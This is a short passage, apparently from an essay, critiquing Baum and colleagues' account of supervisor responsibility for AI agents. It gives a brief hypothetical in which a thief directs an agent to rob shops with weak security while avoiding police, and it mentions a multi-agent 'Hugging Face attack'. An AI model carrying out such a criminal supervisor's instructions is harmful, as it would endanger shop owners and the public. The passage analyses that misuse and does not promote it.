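A thief could use the same four kinds of instruction. He could state how much money he wants, rule out pharmacies, tell the agent to prefer shops with weak security, and have it ask before doing anything that might attract the police. Baum and colleagues do not discuss criminal users, and their approach relies on duties that come with a legitimate role, such as a supervisor's duty to her students.

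They also limit their analysis of responsibility to one person who supervises one or more agents. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with each other or institutions that take the supervisor's place. Both limits exclude the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated their work on a task that a company had set.
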